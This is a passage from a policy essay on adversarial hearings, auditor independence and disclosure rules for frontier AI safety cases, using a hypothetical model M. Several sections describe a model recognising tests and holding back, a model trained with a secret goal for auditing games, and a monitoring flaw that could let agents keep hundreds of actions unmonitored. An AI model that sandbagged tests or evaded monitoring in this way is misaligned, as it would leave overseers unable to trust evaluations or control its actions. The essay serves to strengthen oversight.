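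Having the auditor act as both critic and judge saves money, and it works well when the auditor is careful and the developer cooperates. It works badly when the auditor makes up its mind too soon. An auditor that concludes in the first week that M held back in tests will probably spend the following weeks looking for more signs of it, and then has to rule on its own theory. An auditor that starts with a good impression of M has the opposite problem, and nobody is assigned to challenge that impression.

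A public advocate is a permanent official, unlike the surveillance court's outside advisers, who generally take part only when the court asks them to. California's Public Advocates Office argues for customers before the commission that regulates the state's utilities. A similar office for AI could learn from each safety case and would not need developers to rehire it. But it would depend on a government budget, and a government that wanted fast AI development could leave it short of staff.

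For a close case, the best arrangement is probably for a public office to appoint and pay a separate challenger for each hearing. The office keeps the records and the experience, while the challenger can be an expert in the particular risk.

### Two advocates or one investigator

Lawyers have long debated whether two opposing advocates establish facts better than one neutral investigator. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended the adversarial system because he thought people who investigate and judge at the same time tend to settle too early on a familiar explanation. Psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, with Allan Lind, tested this idea in 1972. They showed some participants similar cases beforehand to make them expect a particular verdict, and found that hearing two opposing advocates reduced the effect of that expectation.

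In experiments that Thibaut and Walker described in *Procedural Justice* (1975), people who took part in mock disputes generally thought an adversarial procedure fairer than one run by an investigating judge, and even those who lost often thought so. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to the control that parties had over how their side was presented. A developer that has had a full chance to answer its critics may therefore accept a rejection more readily, and the public may trust an approval more.

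But a procedure that feels fair can still get the facts wrong. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial hearings for conflicts over who should get what, and procedures controlled by a neutral third party for disputes about what is true. A hearing on M is mainly about what is true, so their work supports adversarial safety hearings less than people might assume from its findings on fairness.

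In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different argument for advocates, based on how hard people search for evidence. In an example with invented figures, searching for evidence that M is safe and searching for evidence that M is dangerous each cost $100,000 and succeed 40% of the time. The panel approves M if it receives only evidence of safety and rejects M if it receives only evidence of danger. If it receives both or neither, it sends the case back. The audit's funder cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can only base pay on the panel's decision.

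Suppose the funder hires one investigator and pays a bonus when the evidence leads to a clear decision. An investigator who searches one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, because the second search may turn up evidence that cancels out the first. The second search costs $100,000, so the extra 8 percentage points justify it only if the bonus is at least $1.25 million. At that bonus, the funder should expect to pay $600,000 on average.

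Now suppose the funder hires two advocates and pays each one a bonus for a decision in that advocate's favour. An advocate who searches wins when the search succeeds and the opponent's search fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $417,000 makes searching worthwhile, and the expected payment to both advocates together is $200,000, a third of the investigator's. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind could persuade a single investigator to search both sides.

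The advantage of having two advocates comes from having to base their pay on the panel's decision. If the funder could check each finding and pay for it directly, one investigator would have a good reason to look for evidence on both sides. Paying a challenger for every rejected model would also reward exaggeration. A safer arrangement is a flat fee plus a bonus for each defeater the panel upholds, whether or not the panel rejects the model. This weakens the economic case for two advocates, but Fuller's worry about early conclusions still applies.

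There is experimental evidence on the other side too. In 1973 Lind, Thibaut and Walker had law students gather facts for a mock case and found that advocates whose side was weak searched especially hard. Their extra searching made the evidence look more balanced than it was. If M is obviously safe, a determined challenger will still find something to say, and the panel may conclude that the question is close.

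Michael Block and colleagues compared the two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Participants played parties to a dispute in which one side knew a fact that hurt its case. Questioning by a judge was better at revealing that fact when the opponent had no clue to it, but questioning by the opponent was better when the opponent had some clue.

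For M, the clue might be a record that the developer abandoned one test that used better tools. A challenger won't have a clue to every hidden fact, so the panel should also be free to ask its own questions and order its own tests. These experiments were short games with simple facts, so they are better evidence for combining the two procedures than for the exact point where one overtakes the other.

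### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a hearing of this kind, later called the "science court", for scientific disputes in 1967. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political and moral ones, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the judges' findings. A presidential advisory task force that he chaired set out a trial version in 1976. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would accept or dispute each one. Advocates would then argue over the disputed claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, chosen so that they could follow the argument without having a stake in it.

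Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and the physicist Barry Casper doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. They also worried that the court's prestige would turn political disputes into technical ones and leave ordinary people out. Many scientists disliked the adversarial format because an advocate who wants to win has reason to hide the weaknesses of an argument, which a scientist is supposed to volunteer. A skilled cross-examiner can also make an honest expert's uncertainty sound like incompetence.

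The first of these objections came up in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's health effects, but the farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, so the hearing did not take place.

The US Food and Drug Administration came closer in 1980, when three outside scientists held a public hearing on the sweetener aspartame. The manufacturer and critics both presented evidence. The scientists rejected the claim that normal use would cause brain damage, but they recommended against approval until further animal studies had settled whether aspartame might cause brain tumours. The agency's commissioner disagreed with their reading of the tumour evidence and approved aspartame in 1981. The example shows that a two-sided hearing on a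 product's safety is practical, but that a panel's ruling may have little effect if an official can overrule it.

For M, a public authority can answer the critics by making the main value judgement before the hearing and deciding how much risk society should accept. The panel can then rule on whether M stays below that level. Panel members still have to make a value judgement about how cautious to be when they extrapolate from a simulation to a real power station, and they should explain that choice in their ruling.

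The published list of claims is the easiest part of the science court for an audit to copy. If the developer and challenger agree that M failed all 50 attacks, the panel can spend its time on whether M held back.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Criticism may be less effective when the audience knows that the critic is playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues had some groups discuss a problem with a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and others with a member assigned to play devil's advocate. People who faced sincere dissent came up with more and better ideas. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

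This is a problem for the dialectical method and for OpenAI's dissent reports, which both assign the role. Colleagues may treat an assigned objection as a formality, especially if they know its author privately thinks the model is safe. An assigned critic may also stop after raising a respectable number of objections, while someone who is really worried will want to know the answer.

Assigned criticism is still better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Also, Nemeth measured how people think in small groups, but a challenger can also find failed tests, which are equally informative whether or not the challenger believes that M is dangerous.

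An audit can get most of the benefit of both by appointing a challenger who already has doubts. The regulator could ask each candidate to write a page on where M's safety case is most likely to fail, and appoint one whose doubts are specific and testable. It should avoid someone who would oppose any frontier model whatever the evidence, because the panel would soon ignore that person.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

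The best evidence on how pay affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

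The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system, which made several changes at once. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

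Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 56% of the plants that passed (52 of every 93) were breaking the rule. Passing was therefore almost worthless as evidence, since it lowered the chance that a plant was in violation only from 59% to 56%.

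Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking at the same time, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI safety is also harder to check than air pollution, because nobody can measure M's risk of catastrophe the way an engineer measures emissions from a chimney. A second team can still recheck some parts of a safety case, for example by rerunning the 50 attacks or looking for tests that the auditor's report left out.

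A regulator could also test auditors by occasionally giving them a model with a planted flaw and publishing how well they did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed did not have access to the model's internal workings or training data.

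### California's rules for AI auditors

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors with expertise in assessing risk, who are called IVOs, the same name the FRONTIER Act uses for its verifiers.

AB 1405's independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. According to Mondaq, a registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that auditors may not seek or accept a job with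 the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

The rule against evaluating one's own work will matter for the firms that now work inside OpenAI. ITPro reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. This work is useful, but a firm that helped fix M should not be M's auditor or challenger.

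SB 813 is more permissive about money. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The state must also consider whether an IVO is free from the company's control. The law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, though the state could add a limit when it writes the detailed criteria. An IVO that gets 80% of its income from M's developer could therefore have a strong reason to reach a favourable finding, even if its contract offers no bonus for doing so.

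Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. AB 1405 also covers only audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover an auditor who judges whether a safety case is sound.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved several of the two laws' deadlines forward into 2027 and called for recommendations from a group of experts. The experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the resulting report is 85 pages long and aims, among other things, to ensure that auditors assess risk accurately rather than just appearing to.

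The report's proposals would make outside verification compulsory. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, to baseline standards that the state sets. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The experts also want California to consider assigning verifiers to developers itself, as the Gujarat researchers did. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings.

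These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. They also leave part of the payment problem in place, because AI companies would still pay their auditors. The experts proposed a surcharge on those fees, but the money would go to a public computing service. Having the state assign auditors would still help a great deal, because an auditor could no longer lose a client by being strict. None of the measures that the Governor's office and CalMatters list would give anyone the job of arguing against a developer's safety case.

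### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan reports hearing the same from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access.

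The policy researcher Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of competing auditors will make this worse. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would, but a strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl also points out that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

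Shopping for an auditor can lead to a wrongful approval even if every auditor is honest. Suppose M is unsafe, and five auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, independently of one another. If the state assigns one of them, M has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can ask all five in turn and show the panel only a favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A developer should therefore have to name every auditor it approached and hand over every report those auditors started.

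Supporters of licensed verifiers think good rules can control these incentives. The best-known advocate is Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named as the sponsor of an earlier version of SB 813. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would define the outcomes that count as safe and license private organisations to test for them. Developers that opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this arrangement keeps technical findings separate from political decisions. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and a verifier that let unsafe systems through could lose its licence.

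The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell that a verifier has been lenient. Catastrophes should be extremely rare, so a careless verifier could approve unsafe models for years without anything going wrong. Repeat tests and planted flaws would reveal carelessness much sooner, which makes Fathom's argument considerably stronger. Without those checks, the history of the rating agencies seems a better guide to what would happen.

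Scholl considers random assignment, which was part of the proposed remedy for the rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition meant to improve the tests. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors did not choose their clients but could still earn more by being accurate, which suggests a way around this problem. A regulator could give more assignments to the verifiers that find the most planted flaws. Verifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval, though they might become very good at finding planted flaws without improving at finding real ones.

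Pooled funding deals with the payment problem more directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators as well as fund them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking AI companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have and to leave the evaluators full editorial control.

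The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A challenger who has to ask the developer for credits can't easily run a test that the developer doesn't want run.

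### A proposal for filling the seats

The panel could have three members: an expert on the hazard, someone who can judge tests and statistics, and a chair who has run hearings. For M, the hazard expert might be an engineer who protects power stations from hackers. If each member would reach the right answer 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right 84% of the time. Three members who had all worked at the same AI company would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be much smaller.

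Neither side should choose the panel alone. The regulator could draw nine qualified names at random from a public list, and the developer and challenger could each strike three. Suppose the nine range from very lenient to very strict. The developer will strike the three strictest and the challenger the three most lenient, leaving the three in the middle. A developer that chose the panel itself could pick the three most lenient. This works only if the list is balanced, so the regulator should publish how people get onto it and let outsiders object. Running the strikes separately for each area of expertise would keep the mix of skills but require a longer list.

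The regulator would appoint the challenger before the strikes begin and pay them from the common fund. Panel members and challengers would declare any shares in AI companies and recent work for them. A ban on working for the developer for a year before and a year after the hearing would be reasonable, but a much longer one could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. A former employee who left the developer over its approach to safety might make an excellent challenger once the year was up, but should not sit on the panel.

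## What the developer must disclose

A challenger who has only M's safety case can criticize its reasoning but can't tell whether the 50 attacks it reports were the only ones tried, or whether anyone on the testing team thought the simulation was too easy. The developer has that information, so an audit needs rules about what the developer must disclose and who gets to see it.

### What a challenger needs

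The list below is a proposal, though developers have already given outside reviewers some of this material.

| Evidence | What it contains | What the challenger can't contest without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test register | Every test planned or run, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the 50 attacks are the whole record |
| Raw records | A transcript of each attempt, with M's written reasoning | Whether M was unable to break in or stopped for another reason |
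| Checkpoints | Copies of M saved at different points in training | Whether a better test would give a different answer |
| Incident logs | Incidents and near-misses in training and internal use | Whether M behaves outside tests as it does in them |
| Internal dissent | Staff objections and the replies to them | Whether the developer answered an objection or overruled it |
| Access to staff | Private conversations with the people who did the work | Whether the documents leave out something that everyone on the team knows |

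Raw records can change the meaning of a result. Suppose the transcripts show that the simulator crashed in 12 of the 50 attacks, and that in three others M gave up after writing that the target looked like a test. That leaves 35 real failures, which rule out a success rate above about 8%, rather than the 6% that 50 failures would support. The three abandoned attempts weaken the safety case more, because they are direct evidence that M can recognise a test and hold back.

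Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and records of how a company allocates its computing power. Every test of a model uses computing power, so an auditor can compare the allocation records with the list of tests and ask about any use that doesn't match a listed test.

### Registering tests before they start

The best evidence on hidden tests comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 as if they were positive and published three as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but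 the agency's figure was 51%. Turner's team could discover this only because the agency had its own list of trials.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published afterwards did. Other things changed over those decades too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

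A register for M would work similarly. Before each test, the developer records the exact version of M, the claim the test bears on, the tools M will have, the number of attempts, what counts as a break-in and when the testers will stop. The auditor keeps the register, and the developer can add to an entry but can't delete or rewrite it. The developer identifies the version with a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.

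Fixing the number of attempts prevents selective reporting that doesn't feel like cheating. Suppose M breaks in on 2% of attempts. The chance of no break-ins in 50 attempts is then 36%. If there is a break-in, the developer may decide that the simulator was faulty, adjust it and start again. If the adjustments don't change M's success rate, three tries give a 74% chance of at least one series without a break-in, and the safety case can truthfully report 50 attacks without a break-in. With a register, the panel also sees every series that had a break-in and the developer's reason for discarding it.

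AI developers run far more tests than drug companies do and could not write an entry for every quick experiment. A workable compromise is to log experiments automatically and require a full entry for any test that the developer wants to cite in M's favour. Without the automatic log, a developer could experiment until it found a test that M passes and then register that one.

Somebody also has to compare the register with the final report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals that had all promised to enforce good reporting standards, and found that 58 of the trials had discrepancies that needed correcting. Medical journals mostly leave this comparison to readers, but in an audit it could be the challenger's first task.

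### Two legal duties to reveal harmful evidence

A register covers tests, but much of the evidence against a safety case will be in emails, incident reports and people's memories. Two well-known rules in American law require one side to disclose evidence that hurts its case.

The first comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion had done the killing. The companion had confessed to the killing, but the prosecutor withheld the confession from Brady's lawyer. The court held that a prosecutor who suppresses material evidence favourable to the accused violates the right to a fair process, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions required prosecutors to disclose such evidence even if the defence doesn't ask for it, and extended the duty to favourable evidence that only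 the police know about.

The second is the duty of candour at a one-sided hearing. Under Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer at such a hearing must tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". Most US states have adopted the rule in some form.

Evidence disclosed under *Brady* goes to an opponent who has a strong reason to use it, whereas evidence disclosed under Rule 3.3(d) goes to a judge who may not see its significance and has nobody to explain it. Rule 3.3(d) also covers only what the lawyer knows, which was the weakness in the Carter Page applications. A duty modelled on *Brady* would cover more, because M's developer would be responsible for what its testers and contractors know.

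The weakness of *Brady* is that the prosecutor decides what is material. Courts ask whether there is a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result, and a prosecutor who is convinced of the defendant's guilt will seldom think so. The same would happen if the developer decided what was material to M's safety. Suppose a panel that approves at 80% confidence is 90% confident that M is safe. Four teams at the developer each know one unfavorable fact, and each fact is 0.8 times as likely if M is safe as if it isn't. Any one fact would lower the panel's confidence only to 88%, so each team can honestly call its own fact immaterial. If the facts are independent, all four together lower it to 79%, and the panel rejects M. Courts consider withheld evidence as a whole, but only after somebody has discovered it.

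Concealed evidence can take decades to come to light. In 2020 the National Registry of Exonerations reported that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of the 2,400 American exonerations it studied. This shows that a legal duty to disclose is not enough when the side that owes it also controls the files. The 44% figure can't be applied to all trials, because nobody knows how many wrongful convictions remain undiscovered.

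An audit should therefore combine the two rules and drop the test of materiality. The developer would give the challenger and the panel anything its staff or contractors know that someone could reasonably use against a claim in the safety case, whether or not the developer finds it convincing. A developer could abuse this rule by burying the challenger in millions of transcripts, so it should also supply an index, search tools and a short signed list of the items it considers most damaging. A serious omission from that list would be much easier to prove than a failure to judge materiality correctly.

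### What OpenAI agreed to show its assessors

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November 2026, are the closest thing in AI to a set of disclosure rules. They show which points are hard to negotiate, although they govern research that OpenAI invited into the company, not a hearing.

Apollo's scope looks much like part of a safety case. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI will provide selected checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and behaviour those systems flagged. This material covers several rows of the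 table above.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because an assessor who can't see a document can't tell whether the stated reason for withholding it is the real one.

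METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, it had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training are good enough and broad enough. It will see safety-case documents but, according to thezvi, won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an outside evaluator. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI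 uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which would come closer to that job.

### Approved interviewees and attestations

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

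Choosing the interviewees gives a developer a lot of control. Suppose 40 people worked on testing M, and five of them know that it behaved strangely in an abandoned test. A developer that picks six interviewees can easily avoid all five. If the challenger draws six names at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is 58%, and with 12 names it is 85%.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

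Such a rule is sensible because an engineer's informal remark may be wrong or out of date, and requiring an attestation makes someone at the company check it. But suppose an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs for that week fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can't confirm the story, and OpenAI can decline to attest to it. Readers would learn that an attestation is missing but not what the engineer said, so they could not contest the claim that monitoring had worked.

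Redaction causes a similar problem. Apollo will publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Its main remedy in a dispute is therefore publicity, which works slowly. A hearing needs a faster remedy, such as letting the panel's chair read the disputed passage in private and rule within a few days.

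An audit should distinguish between what the panel may hear and what the public may read. A company can have good reasons to keep an engineer's account out of a published report, but those reasons seldom justify withholding it from three panel members who have signed confidentiality agreements and can question the engineer directly, without waiting for an attestation.

### Altman's pledge and Anthropic's arrangement

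On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. The November terms fall well short of that, since an employee can read internal messages and ask any colleague a question. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal that six AI companies signed in September. The Accord requires only independent assessments of safety controls.

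CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. However, bank inspectors work for the government, and banks cannot end their access.

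| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see |
| Staff | People OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Conclusions | Apollo writes its own | METR writes its own, and Anthropic can't veto them |
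| Redactions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Narrowly defined categories |
| Response to a redaction | Apollo can explain its effect on the conclusions | METR can publicly question it without revealing the content |
| Off limits | What OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |

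Excluding model architecture from disclosure could matter more than it seems to. Many safety cases rely on staff and monitoring systems being able to read a model's reasoning, and some architectures may make that reasoning harder to read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture can test whether the written reasoning matches the model's behaviour, but can't contest the developer's explanation of why it should.

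METR's terms are also the exception at Anthropic. The company is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, so outside pressure may have helped. METR (2026) has since published reviews of two sections of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November.

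### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It did not publish details of the breach or directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which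 policies the researchers had broken.

The researchers dispute this. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She said that she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to end it, and that when she opened a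 confidential message by accident, she told the executive soon afterwards.

In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders within their mandates and in discussion with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a reason to abandon its outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and it signed an agreement with METR the following month.

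Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they have seen neither OpenAI's investigation nor the messages in question. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, an employee who has heard only the public version can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, so the cautious choice is to say little. Before an audit begins, a developer can reduce this problem by giving staff written permission to discuss specified subjects with the challenger.

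### Protection for staff witnesses

Staff at AI companies complained about this gap long before the dismissals. In a 2024 open letter, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*. In May 2024 OpenAI removed contract clauses that let it take back stock options and required employees to stay silent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

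California's SB 53 has since filled part of the gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

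The law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. It also covers reports of serious danger better than ordinary doubts. An engineer who thinks that M's simulation was too easy may not have reasonable cause to believe that anyone is in danger, yet the challenger most needs to hear that kind of opinion.

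A law on safety-case hearings could add the auditor, challenger and panel to the list of protected recipients and protect any honest answer to their questions. The challenger should be able to interview staff without a manager present, and the developer should have to tell the panel before it dismisses anyone who gave evidence in the past year. The developer could still dismiss a witness who leaked secrets, but it would have to give its reasons to the panel, which could check them.

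### Secure rooms and protected computers

Developers have good reason to keep some information secret. Some of it would help attackers, and AI companies also worry that evaluators will later take what they have learned to a rival. Audits need to protect this information while still letting someone argue about it.

The simplest method is for the challenger to examine the evidence at the developer's offices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI in July and August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the two reviewers, who used company devices that stayed in the building. The reviewers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. Even under these restrictions, they found flaws, including a serious one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being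 monitored.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public received a broad summary. The two organisations had agreed not to reveal what OpenAI redacted from it. With only the summary, an outside security expert can't contest how serious a flaw was or whether OpenAI's fix addresses it. Even a challenger inside the room can't rerun the data on independent equipment, so the panel should be able to order a second team to repeat important checks.

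A computing enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run the challenger's program on the developer's data without showing either side the other's material. The challenger could therefore test M without being able to copy its weights, and without revealing the test questions to the developer. The enclave can also produce a signed record of the program and the model file it used. If the hash of that file matches the one in the test register, the challenger knows that the developer didn't substitute a safer model. But the challenger can't tell whether the developer loaded all the relevant records, because a program can only search the data it receives. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest a related method in which an AI system summarises or analyses the material for the auditor, who then has to rely on that system to pick out everything important.

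### Cleared challengers and closed sessions

Another approach is to clear particular people to see everything. METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR (METR, 2026). A regulator could keep a list of challengers who have passed background checks and accepted penalties for leaks. This would shrink the pool of critics, because a researcher who fails the check or refuses the conditions couldn't contest any claim that rests on the closed evidence, however well they know the subject.

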